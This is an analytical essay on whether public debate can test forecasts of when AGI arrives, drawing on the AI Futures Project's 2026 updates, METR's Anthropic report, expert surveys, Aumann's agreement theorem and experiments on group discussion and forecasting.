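# Public debate as a test of AI timeline predictions

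## What is predicted about AI timelines, and what a debate could test

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Most attention goes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people do. Researchers build timelines by surveying specialists, by pooling many people's predictions on forecasting websites, and by extrapolating from measurements such as computing power or the length of task that an AI system can finish alone. Companies, investors and governments plan around these forecasts, even though they differ by decades. Much of the evidence is public and all sides cite it, which makes a moderated debate between forecasters appealing. Whether a debate could show who has the better case depends on what each forecaster has predicted.

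### Forecasts as of December 2026

Some of the earliest predicted dates come from the AI Futures Project, a research group known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates AI research. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) predicts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher", good enough for a company to do without human researchers, will probably arrive in 2027. It also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director and its most bullish forecaster, had given only even odds that the AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

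The largest reason for the change was a report of 5 November from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised them, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under their most aggressive model in August, the chance of a figure that high by November was less than 4 per cent.

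Other readers of the METR report changed their predictions less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but gave the AI researcher a somewhat less than 50 per cent chance of arriving in 2027. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones objected that the report "is missing too much". Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders debating the report therefore cannot inspect the data behind its conclusion, and a moderator cannot provide it.

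Wider groups forecast later dates, but their forecasts are also older. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, had a median of about 2033 for AGI in early 2026, against about 2070 in 2020, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND. The review also covers an expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. In the panel's November 2025 results, the median expert expected AI by 2040 to be comparable to a "technology of the century", which is a forecast of impact rather than ability. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, whose combined answers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A similar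 survey a year earlier gave 2060. The 2023 survey's age probably explains some of the gap between 2027 and 2047.

The rest has much to do with the events behind the dates, which differ a good deal.

| Event | What has to be true | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | 60% by January 2030 (Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project, August 2026) |
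| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely during 2027 (Lifland and colleagues, November 2026) |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 (Lifland and colleagues, November 2026) |
| AGI on Metaculus | AI meets criteria that the site wrote in advance, a lower bar than many definitions of AGI | Median about 2033 (Sarma and colleagues, early 2026) |
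| High-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2047 (Grace and colleagues, autumn 2023) |
| Full automation of labour | For every occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 (Grace and colleagues, autumn 2023) |

### How a forecaster states a timeline

A timeline that anyone can check names an event, gives a probability for each date, and includes resolution criteria, the written rule that decides whether the event has happened. In August, for example, Halstead gave the Automated Coder a 60 per cent chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80 per cent chance by January 2035. His median date, the date by which he thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, falls before 2030. But he also left a 20 per cent chance that the Automated Coder arrives after January 2035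 or never, which the median alone doesn't show. The group's mathematical model had produced 70 and nearly 90 per cent, but Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered both figures by hand.

The form of the question also affects the answer. Grace and colleagues asked a randomly chosen half of their respondents for the years in which a milestone would reach a probability of 10, 50 and 90 per cent. They asked the other half for the probability at fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Both halves read the same definition of high-level machine intelligence, but the first half's answers put a 50 per cent chance of it 17 years away and the second half's put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally. A moderator who asks one guest "when?" and the other "how likely by 2035?" could create a similar gap between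 two people who hold the same view.

Resolution criteria also have a drawback, because a website has to choose something that a stranger can verify, which narrows the target. Sarma and colleagues think this narrowing probably makes the website's dates earlier than those of expert surveys. Without criteria, though, almost no outcome can prove a prediction wrong. Anthropic predicted in March 2025 that "powerful AI systems" would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. That period has now begun, and whether the prediction comes true depends heavily on what "powerful" means. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* draws on a definition from an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to restate the prediction so that events could prove it false. It also describes what would have to happen in the years up to 2027 for the prediction to be on course. The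 post considers the prediction unlikely to come true but gives the company credit for making one.

Timeline predictions also depend on the conditions they assume. Until August 2026 the members of the AI Futures Project had not settled whether they were forecasting what will happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. Their published notes implied the first, while some members were assuming the second. They now forecast on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Since professional forecasters overlooked this ambiguity for more than a year, two debaters could easily miss it too.

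Predicted dates shift most when the event changes from "AI can do the work" to "AI has replaced the worker". Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it, from when it spreads into ordinary products and workflows and when it measurably affects jobs and output. A hypothetical forecaster might expect that by 2030 AI will be able to do everything an insurance clerk does. Asked when AI will have replaced most insurance clerks, she may answer 2050 or 2070 if she reasons from the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector trailed adoption by two to four decades, or 2033 if she reasons from ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months. Her opinion of the technology is the same in both cases. Similarly, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who sees no major effect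 on labour until 2045 can both be right.

The questionnaire does not support treating the gap between the table's two survey dates, 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, as a measurement of this lag. Sarma and colleagues read it that way, saying that the later date requires economic deployment as well as ability, but respondents were told in both questions to consider feasibility, not adoption. Different people answered the two questions, 1,714 for tasks and 774 for occupations, so the 69-year gap is not the difference between any one person's answers. Grace and colleagues found the gap surprising and could not explain it. Thinking first about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, may have affected the second group's answers, or some respondents may have considered adoption despite the instruction. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also showed a gap of more than sixty years. Each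 side in a debate should therefore give a date for ability and a date for replacement, under the same wording, before anyone starts to argue.

### Why forecasters with the same evidence disagree

Agreeing on definitions would remove only some of the dispute, according to the RAND review by Sarma and colleagues. They write that "substantial disagreement remains" when definitions and information are constant, and that people with similar training in the same organisation often draw very different conclusions from the same data. This claim is central for anyone who hopes to learn from a debate, but the evidence for it is weaker than the wording suggests. The researchers synthesised existing literature and did not test how much experts still disagree when given identical definitions and evidence. Language models also drafted most of the text. The researchers set the outline, checked the facts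 and revised the drafts, correcting invented citations and overstated claims, and each co-author checked every reference at the end.

Still, the claim fits other evidence. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 81 per cent and another quarter gave only 30 per cent. The question leaves little room for dispute over definitions, so differing definitions probably don't explain the gap, though the experts may have known different things.

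Sarma and colleagues trace the remaining dispute to three cruxes, that is, questions whose answers would change a forecaster's mind about the date.

**Capability.** Forecasters disagree about whether existing methods will reach AGI if companies add computing power and data. Those who think they will point out that performance has improved along a predictable curve over several orders of magnitude of computing power, and see no reason in principle for this to stop. They tend to expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Those who disagree argue that performance may keep improving without reaching AGI, because they think today's systems lack an internal model of the world and the ability to reason about causes. Their predictions range from the 2030s to the 2050s and beyond.

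**Takeoff** predictions concern how fast progress will become once AI does much of the research on AI. In Tom Davidson's model of this feedback loop, which the RAND review describes, whether the transition is gradual or sudden depends largely on the assumed speed of automation.

**Diffusion** is the speed at which AI ability turns into economic change. A forecaster who expects AGI soon may still think that regulation, the slow reorganisation of firms or a shortage of robots will delay the transformation of the economy until the 2040s.

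The METR report of November is mainly evidence about takeoff. Someone who doubts that current methods can reach general intelligence may accept that these methods have doubled the pace of work at Anthropic and still expect them to stall, and someone who expects slow diffusion has little reason to change their view. This may partly explain why reactions to the report were uneven.

### What a debate could deliver

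The word "debate" covers several formats. In a moderated dialogue, a neutral chair questions the disputants and keeps them on topic but doesn't declare a winner. In an audience-voted debate, listeners vote before and after, and the side that gains more support wins. In a judged debate, appointed judges choose the winner and give their reasons. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents agree beforehand what evidence would count for each side, then do the research together. In a bet, two people stake money on opposite outcomes, with a written rule for settling the bet.

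A debate might uncover the source of a disagreement by asking each side how its date would change if some fact turned out differently. In the AI Futures Project's November update, for example, using the 1.7-fold speed-up in the model gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Adding an estimate of a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 made the predictions later. A simple extrapolation from what AI company staff report about their own productivity gave mid-2028. An opponent who distrusts staff surveys could challenge the estimates that rely on them. Forecasters seem to need help finding such points of disagreement. Of the 671 researchers whom Grace and colleagues asked, 44 per cent thought that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the date of high-level machine intelligence, although the survey's answers on that date ranged widely.

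A debate might also change somebody's belief. Such a change is easy to record but hard to interpret, because either a good argument or a skilled speaker could have caused it. Large changes also happen without debate. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the November revision followed a measurement.

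A debate would be most useful if it produced a set of early indicators, which are events due soon to which the two sides give different probabilities because of their wider disagreement. The speed-up of 1.7 times by November would have been a good indicator if a rival had publicly given it 20 per cent in August and both sides had agreed to accept METR's estimate. The arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is a poor indicator for comparing the forecasts of Lifland and colleagues with those of Mowshowitz. If they gave it 60 and 45 per cent, for example, its arrival would favour the higher forecast by a ratio of only four to three, and its failure to arrive would favour the lower one by about as little.

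None of this establishes when AGI will arrive. Disputants who find their crux know which question to study but still lack the answer, and if they converge, they may both be wrong. An early indicator is useful only to the extent that both sides accept the link between the near event and the distant one. A sceptic about current methods may expect impressive results next year and a standstill afterwards. A single outcome also doesn't refute a probabilistic forecast. If no Automated Coder exists in January 2030, Halstead can point out that he gave that outcome a 40 per cent chance. And because the AI Futures Project now forecasts only for a world without a deliberate slowdown, the kind of pause its own forecasters call for would leave their dates untested.

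## Why public argument might, or might not, reveal the better forecast

If two forecasters reason well, start from the same assumptions and trust each other, a long conversation should close a twenty-year gap between their predicted dates. There is a mathematical proof of this, and it is the most optimistic argument for debate. Economists and psychologists have also argued that an audience can learn even from debaters who are neither frank nor impartial. A public debate about AI timelines only partly meets the conditions for these arguments.

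### The agreement theorem

Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that two people cannot hold different probabilities for an event if they have the same priors and their current probabilities are common knowledge. A prior is the probability a person gives before seeing any particular evidence. Common knowledge means that both people know something, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Two people who trust each other can reach this state by telling each other their probabilities, without revealing their evidence.

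Aumann's own example can be told as a card game. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and asks Ann and Ben how likely it is that the number is 1 or 4. Ann learns only whether the card is from the lower pair or the upper pair, and Ben learns only whether it is the 4. The card is the 1. Ann knows that it is 1 or 2, so her estimate is 50 per cent. Ben has ruled out the 4, so his is one in three. Each can work out the other's estimate, yet they still differ. Then Ben says his estimate aloud, which reveals that the card is not the 4. If Ann had seen the upper pair, she would now know that the card was the 3 and drop to zero. She says 50 per cent, so Ben concludes that the card is 1 or 2 and changes his estimate to 50 per cent.

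Ben learned something from Ann's refusal to change her mind. Listeners can learn from a forecaster's refusal in a public debate in the same way, but only if they believe she would have changed her mind had her evidence been weaker, so they learn nothing when the forecaster is someone who never concedes.

In theory, agreement need not take long. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that if the number of possible situations is finite, the exchange ends in agreement after a finite number of rounds, according to *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson later found that the amount of communication needed for approximate agreement does not depend on how much each person knows.

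Real discussions rarely go this way. Aaronson remarks in *The Complexity of Agreement* that people who discuss a contested topic will most likely become more convinced of what they already believed. The theorem's assumptions are demanding enough to explain this. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) calls common knowledge of each other's beliefs a strong assumption, and the proof also requires each person to assume that the other revises beliefs by the same rule and only on true information. Aumann also observed that people who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic errors. The psychologist Amos Tversky suggested to him in conversation that people may disregard information that is unpleasant or conflicts with their earlier views.

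For timelines, the theorem is therefore more useful for explaining why people still disagree than for predicting that they will agree. If Kokotajlo and a sceptic still differ after hours of talk, they started from different priors, one distrusts the other, at least one has reasoned badly, or they have not finished talking. A moderator can look into each of these.

### Why meeting in the middle is not a sign of success

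Suppose two forecasters both start with a 20 per cent probability that some AI milestone will arrive by 2030. Each then sees a private piece of evidence that is four times as likely if the milestone is coming by 2030 as if it is not, which is a likelihood ratio of 4. The update is easiest to calculate in odds, the chance for divided by the chance against. A probability of 20 per cent is odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying by 4 gives 1 to 1, so each forecaster alone arrives at 50 per cent.

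How the two forecasters should update after talking depends on where their evidence came from. If the two pieces are independent, meaning that neither would help to predict the other once the outcome was known, someone who has seen both should multiply the starting odds by 4 twice. The odds become 4 to 1, and both forecasters should move to 80 per cent. If they had both read the same report, they have only one piece of evidence between them and should stay at 50 per cent. Both forecasters give 50 per cent before they talk in either case, so a moderator who collected only their numbers would announce a consensus and could not tell the two cases apart.

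The same arithmetic covers forecasters who start out apart.

| Evidence (shared prior of 20%) | First forecaster alone | Second forecaster alone | Midpoint | After sharing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, ratios of 4 and 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| The same evidence, ratio of 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Independent, ratios of 4 and 16 | 50% | 80% | 65% | 94% |
| Independent, ratios of 4 and ¼ | 50% | 6% | 28% | 20% |

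Two forecasters who disagree should settle on the midpoint of their estimates only if they had the same evidence all along. If both started at 20 per cent, and independent evidence moved one to 50 and the other to 80, both should reach 94 after sharing it, which is higher than either believed before the debate. Debaters who split the difference have probably been polite to each other, and an audience should not mistake their agreement for progress.

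The opposite mistake is to count one piece of evidence twice. A forecaster who has read a report and hears a colleague say 50 per cent, without knowing that the colleague read the same report, may wrongly raise their own estimate to 80. Among many people, this becomes an information cascade, in which people adopt each other's stated beliefs and the apparent consensus grows without any new evidence. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives this as one reason for being reluctant to state timeline probabilities at all. Another is that a number alone leaves out the model used to reach it, which is the useful part.

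Aumann's paper gives an example in which exchanging only probabilities may not settle a disagreement quickly. Two people privately toss the same coin, whose bias they don't know. One gets three heads and a tail, the other three tails and a head, and they announce probabilities of two thirds and one third that the next toss will be heads. Neither knows how many tosses the other made. Each could have announced the same probability after a single toss, so each may give more weight to their own. Aumann's theorem implies that they would eventually agree if they kept announcing updated probabilities, but they would agree much sooner if each said they had made four tosses.

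Two experts can also agree on an estimate that is far from the one they would reach by sharing all their information, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out. In *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021), Frongillo and colleagues give the example of Alice and Bob, who each see the result of a private coin toss and must estimate the chance that the two results differ. Each says 50 per cent whatever their own coin shows, so they agree from the start, and repeating their estimates changes nothing. If they showed each other the coins, they would know the answer immediately.

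Frongillo and colleagues also identify a condition under which agreement does imply accuracy. Roughly, the two people's information must be substitutes, meaning that each piece is worth less to someone who already has the other. Two surveys of AI company staff are probably substitutes. But suppose one forecaster knows how much AI speeds up researchers' work, and another knows whether that work or computing power is what limits progress. Neither fact helps much in predicting the date without the other. Forecasters with such complementary knowledge can agree on a date and both be badly wrong, so a debate should bring out their reasons even when their dates match.

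Aumann's theorem leaves out much of what a debate between well-read AI forecasters might be good for. Most evidence about timelines is public, so the forecasters can mainly offer each other arguments, such as a historical case that one of them had overlooked or a flaw in an extrapolation. The ideal reasoners in Aumann's proof could learn nothing from an argument, because they have already drawn every conclusion that their evidence supports.

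### Rival advocates and hidden facts

Courts rely on advocates who want to win, on the theory that each side will bring out the facts the other would rather hide. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examined this theory with a model in which interested parties give a decision-maker verifiable information, so they can withhold facts but cannot invent them.

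Competition between the parties may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and what the parties want. Such a decision-maker can treat a party's silence as a sign that the facts don't favor it. For example, if a company has measured its AI's effect on its own research but declines to publish the figure, the decision-maker can guess that the figure does not help the company's case. If the decision-maker is naive or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough to reveal all the relevant information. But when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the need for a sophisticated decision-maker, because a fact that harms one side then helps the other.

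A debate between a forecaster who says 2028 and one who says 2050 seems to meet this condition, but on some matters the two have the same interest. Neither gains by dwelling on how poorly long-range technology forecasts have done, and if both have worked for AI companies, neither may be free to discuss unpublished results. Facts that both sides prefer to omit will not come up unless the moderator raises them. Milgrom and Roberts also assume that the information can be verified. Outsiders cannot verify the key evidence in METR's November report, because Anthropic redacted it.

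*Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) relaxed the assumption that nobody can lie. In its model, two senders know the truth and want the listener to make opposite decisions. Either can misreport, but faces a penalty that depends on the size of the misrepresentation. The model has equilibria in which the listener learns everything, but Vaccari considers them implausible. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) builds on a later version of his result. If the truth lies outside a certain middle range, both senders report it accurately. Inside that range they randomise their reports, so the listener can't rely on them.

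This suggests that adversarial debate works best on lopsided questions and worst on close ones. A debate might refute the claim that AI has made no progress in five years, but do little to help people choose between forecasts of 2031 and 2036. The 2026 paper also gives less support to competition than its title might imply, because it compares two rival senders with the least informative outcome that a single sender could produce. In the most informative single-sender outcome, the listener learns everything, so adding a rival cannot improve on it.

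These models are hard to apply to timelines mainly because the senders in Vaccari's model know the answer and decide whether to reveal it, but nobody knows when AGI will arrive. Competition may expose a selective chart or an omitted survey, but it cannot reveal a date that neither side knows.

### Why listeners may judge better than speakers

The psychological argument for debate starts from the observation that people who reason alone tend to look for support for what they already think. Mercier and Sperber argue in *Why do humans reason?* that this is to be expected if reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with others. Someone trying to convince others has little use for points against their own position, while listeners need to tell good arguments from bad ones to avoid being misled without rejecting everything.

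In *The Argumentative Theory*, Mercier writes that people are biased and lazy when they produce arguments, but demanding and fairly objective when they evaluate other people's. They are lazy in that they don't try to anticipate every objection. They offer a serviceable argument, then answer whichever objection comes. If this is right, opening statements are the weakest part of a debate, and when each guest speaks for fifteen minutes without interruption, the audience hears only arguments that haven't been improved in response to objections.

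On this account, the speakers' bias matters less because they divide the work. The forecaster who expects AGI in 2028 looks for evidence of acceleration, her opponent looks for flaws in it, and together they search more thoroughly than either would alone. Mercier expects the best results when people disagree and can reply to each other. If they already agree, they tend to pile up unexamined reasons for their shared view, which may become more extreme. A panel of four people with short timelines could therefore leave its audience more confident but no better informed.

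A public debate fits this account imperfectly, because the audience cannot answer back. Mercier separately considers people who hear arguments without being able to discuss them. A decent argument may sway those with weak opinions, but those with strong opinions think of counterarguments, hear no reply to them, and may end up more certain than before. For example, if an economist in the audience thinks "but electricity took forty years" and no speaker addresses electricity, she may take the silence as support.

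Mercier also notes that participants must share some incentive for dialogue to work, even if it is only a wish to hold more accurate beliefs. Much of the evidence that the best answer wins in groups comes from logical and mathematical problems, where anyone can recognise the correct solution once someone explains it. People can't recognise a correct AI timeline this way. A listener may notice that an argument about computing power is circular and still be unable to tell whether its figures are correct.

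### Objections to public debate

An experienced speaker can defeat a better forecaster who needs a minute to think. The usual reply is that an opponent can expose a rhetorical trick, and Mercier cites evidence that people who care about an issue respond much more to good arguments than to weak ones. That helps less if only one of the debaters is skilled. This is a serious objection to treating the audience's vote as a measure of accuracy, but it matters less when the purpose of the debate is to find cruxes, because even a clumsy speaker can admit that she would move her date to 2040 if the next measurement showed no acceleration.

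False claims are also quicker to make than to refute. It takes five seconds to say that AI progress has stalled, and several minutes to explain which measurements contradict this, over what period, and how far to trust them. Penalties can partly offset this advantage, since misreporting in Vaccari's model becomes less attractive as the penalty for it rises. In a live debate, the penalty comes from an opponent who knows the data and from a permanent record that others can check. But it often comes after the audience has left, which favours written exchanges over live ones. Requiring debaters to submit evidence beforehand can narrow the gap.

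Debaters have reasons not to change their minds in public. Someone known for predicting an early date has followers, and perhaps funders, who expect her to defend it. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord observes that supporters of each camp pick winners and gloat when new evidence favours their side. The argument from division of labour partly answers this objection, because the audience can learn from two stubborn advocates even if neither learns from the other. Forecasters do sometimes revise in public, as the AI Futures Project did in November, but the group was not debating an opponent who would claim victory. Debaters who expect to lose face by conceding will also avoid saying what would change their minds, so the search for cruxes fails too.

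Organisers tend to invite famous people and people with extreme views. Strongly opposed speakers come closest to the situation in which Milgrom and Roberts found competition most useful, but they also give a distorted picture of the dispute. Ord compares the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil for AI that could replace 99 per cent of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but each had spread probability over so many years that the three distributions overlapped a good deal. A debate that labelled one of them "2027" and another "2045" would hide the overlap. It might even create a dispute where there is none. One speaker may be stressing that AGI could come within a few years and the other that it will more likely take ten or twenty, and Ord's own forecast is consistent with both statements.

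Ord goes further and argues that asking who is right is the wrong approach for most people. Well-informed experts have disagreed for years, and a listener who adopts one expert's narrow range must assume that the others are very unlikely to see things more clearly. Ord recommends a broad distribution instead, and suggests that blending the forecasts of those three experts would be a reasonable way to form one. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80 per cent range of 3 to 100 years ahead.

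This is sound advice for someone who cannot examine the experts' reasons, but blending has the same weakness as taking a midpoint. If two experts at 50 per cent hold independent evidence, blending leaves the listener at 50 when the combined evidence supports 80. A debate that showed where each expert's confidence came from could improve on the blend by changing how much probability goes to each decade, though the resulting distribution might well remain broad. Ord's argument is therefore a stronger objection to debates that declare a winner than to those that compare full distributions.

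Nobody can check a timeline forecast on the night of the debate, because the milestone is still years away, so the audience rewards what sounds plausible now. Supporters of debate can reply that much of what the speakers say can be checked immediately, including whether a chart shows what a speaker claims and whether two people are using the same definition. They can also ask for early indicators. Neither reply makes the audience's vote evidence about the date itself, because a vote taken before any indicator has resolved measures how persuasive the speakers were.

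The most serious objection is that sharing evidence may not bring together forecasters who start with different priors. Suppose that one forecaster starts at 20 per cent and another at 5, and each holds independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. Using only their own evidence, they reach 50 and about 17 per cent. After sharing everything, they reach 80 and about 46. Both have updated correctly from their priors, but the gap between them is slightly wider than before. Very strong evidence would bring them together, since a combined ratio of 1,000 would put both above 98 per cent, but debates about AI timelines seldom produce evidence that strong.

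Scholars have long disagreed about whether rational people can have different priors. The economist John Harsanyi held that people's probabilities should differ only when their information does. Aumann thought that his theorem might count against this view, because people who respect each other do disagree, though he did not consider the evidence conclusive. Aaronson replies to the objection by asking where the different priors came from. If they came from different lives, then the two people began with the same prior and have since learned different things, so the theorem applies again.

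A public debate may reveal only part of the reasoning behind a forecast. A forecaster's sense of how fast technology changes may reflect thirty years in a semiconductor firm or an economics department, and she cannot convey that experience in two hours. But she can say which precedent she reasons from. If one debater starts from the slow electrification of factories and the other from the spread of ChatGPT, the audience can at least see where they differ, and the debaters can discuss which precedent AI resembles more.

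### Whether any decision depends on the answer

A debate that met all these objections might still not be worth holding. Some campaigners for a pause in AI development argue that more discussion of timelines changes nothing important. In their view, people have known for years that the danger is too great and too near, and a good plan should work whether AGI takes three years or ten, without being overturned by each new forecast. They report meeting people who abandon projects that would have peaked in 2029 for quicker and worse ones, or who rule out a doctorate as if no work done before finishing it, or after the median forecast date for AGI, could matter.

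Others who work on AI policy add that accurate forecasts often help less than expected. Some people at OpenAI were highly confident in 2020 that language and image generation would improve greatly by 2022, but they found that knowing this did little to prepare them, and they still had to examine each system when it arrived. On this view, rules for assessing risk, competent officials and basic safety research are worth having on any plausible timeline.

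The reply is that some choices do depend on dates. A charitable foundation has to decide how much to spend now and how much to keep. For someone who gives AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving within twenty years, a technology that needs thirty years to have its effect loses more than half its value if AGI would make it redundant. A campaigner who wants to influence the American government needs to know whether this administration or a later one will make the important decisions. Ord calculated a 28 per cent chance that AI would match top experts during the current presidential term and a 35 per cent chance that it would do so during the next. He used a forecast that Kokotajlo had published earlier in 2026, which Kokotajlo's group has since superseded with its November revision. Ord thinks it is a mistake to plan only for the more likely term.

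Ord also makes this kind of calculation about his own work. A book takes about five years to have much influence, and he thinks there is roughly a 20 per cent chance that transformative AI will arrive within that time. He no longer thinks it is too late to write a book, because it would still have a good chance of mattering. The case for writing one would be much weaker if he put the chance of transformative AI at 80 per cent.

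Defenders of timeline research and critics who think it overrated disagree less than they seem to. At least some critics grant that AGI in one year would call for different plans than AGI in a hundred, and defenders agree that nobody should change careers with each month's news. A debate that moves a listener's median forecast from 2032 to 2034 will seldom be useful in practice. A student choosing between a five-year doctorate and a job needs to know how likely AGI is to arrive before she graduates, and she will not learn that from a debate in which each side defends a single date.

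## Experiments on arguing, judging and forecasting

Researchers can measure whether argument brings people closer to the truth only if they already know the truth or will soon learn it. Their experiments therefore use questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, the plot of a short story, or the outcome of a political crisis. The arrival date of AGI is unknown and years away, and most forecasters share the same evidence about it. The experimental results may therefore apply to only some parts of a timeline debate.

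### Whether discussion improves estimates

The Delphi method, developed in the 1950s, replaces a meeting with a series of questionnaires. A coordinator collects estimates from experts separately, sends everyone a summary of the answers, often with reasons, and asks for new estimates, usually more than once. Because the answers are anonymous, senior or forceful members should have less influence, and nobody loses face by changing an estimate. Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007) called traditional meetings inefficient and ineffective for forecasting, and compared two replacements, Delphi and prediction markets. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens.

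A laboratory test by two of them gave this view only weak support. In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) asked 227 people ten factual questions whose answers were percentages. Eleven groups used each method. (Members of a nominal group write down their own estimates before and after a discussion.) Overall, there was no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the four methods. Delphi matched ordinary meetings on eight questions and beat them on two. With so few groups, the test could have missed a modest advantage. Also, no participant held a piece of the answer that the others lacked, so the groups had little information to combine.

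The thesis *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* describes a field experiment on long-term forecasting in which markets did as well as Delphi, a method that collects estimates in anonymous rounds. On this evidence, anonymous rounds are unlikely to produce the right date for AGI when a meeting would not. But anonymity did not make the estimates less accurate, which is a modest argument for using it when forecasters have reputations to protect.

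Discussion has a better record with real events. IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, sponsored a two-year tournament in which five university groups competed to forecast geopolitical events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the methods of one entrant, the Good Judgment Project, which trained forecasters in probability, put some of them in teams, and grouped the top 2 per cent together. Mellers and colleagues found support for all three measures. Team members could share information and discuss the reasons for their forecasts. A later analysis, *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants about 199 events. Working in a team was among the main predictors of accuracy, along with training, intelligence, political knowledge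 and open-mindedness.

Teammates, however, share a goal. A good argument from one helps the others forecast better, whereas a debater who accepts an opponent's argument concedes a point in public. The teams also learned within two years which of their reasons were good. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, present such contests as a way to reveal who forecasts more accurately on which topics, but nobody has such a record on the arrival of AGI. A team could share bad reasons for a decade before any event corrected it. Tournament questions about AI that resolve within a year or two restore some of that feedback, but answering them well doesn't show that a team can forecast accurately twenty years ahead.

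The most striking result in favour of discussion comes from *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017), which reports an experiment on a live audience of 5,180 people. Each person first had 20 seconds to answer each of eight general-knowledge questions, including the height of the Eiffel Tower. The audience then split into groups of five, which had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone. The researchers had complete data for 280 groups, or 1,400 people. Averaging the agreed answers of four groups produced 49 per cent less error than averaging the first guesses of all 1,400 people.

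One group's answer was no better than the average of five independent first guesses, and the advantage appeared only with three or more groups. Guessing a second time did not explain the advantage, since averaging people's second guesses on questions the groups had not discussed reduced the error by less than 3 per cent. In a laboratory repeat with 100 people, participants reported that they had mainly shared arguments and reasoned together. Navajas and colleagues also tried seven mechanical rules, such as taking the median or following the most confident member, and none was as accurate as the groups.

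Discussion seems to have helped in two ways. A group's agreed answer was less biased than the average of its members' first guesses. Discussion also made guesses more alike within each group and more different between groups, so errors in opposite directions cancelled when the researchers averaged across groups. The average of five revised guesses, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average first guess of the whole auditorium. This suggests holding several small debates out of earshot of each other and averaging the results, instead of holding one large debate.

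Averaging cancels errors when groups make different mistakes, but on AGI they may well make the same one. Suppose that each group's median date is typically eight years from the truth. If the groups' errors are independent, the typical error of their average is eight years divided by the square root of the number of groups, which is four years for four groups and less than one year for a hundred. Now suppose that half of the average squared error comes from something that misleads every group in the same direction, such as a flaw in a report that they have all read. The typical error for four groups is then 8 × √(½ + ½ ÷ 4), or about 6.3 years, and adding more groups cannot bring it below about 5.7 years.

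Navajas and colleagues mention a view among researchers that people should pool their numbers when making predictions and exchange reasons when solving problems. A timeline forecast involves both, since the date is a prediction but whether computing power or researchers' time limits progress is closer to a problem. A minute of argument might help more with that question than another survey.

### Whether judges find the truth by hearing two sides

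In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems would argue for opposite answers and a person would choose between them. The experiments that followed also test, more generally, whether a listener who lacks the facts can tell which of two better-informed speakers is right. Most compare a debate with a session in which the judge questions a single advocate, who defends the correct answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise.

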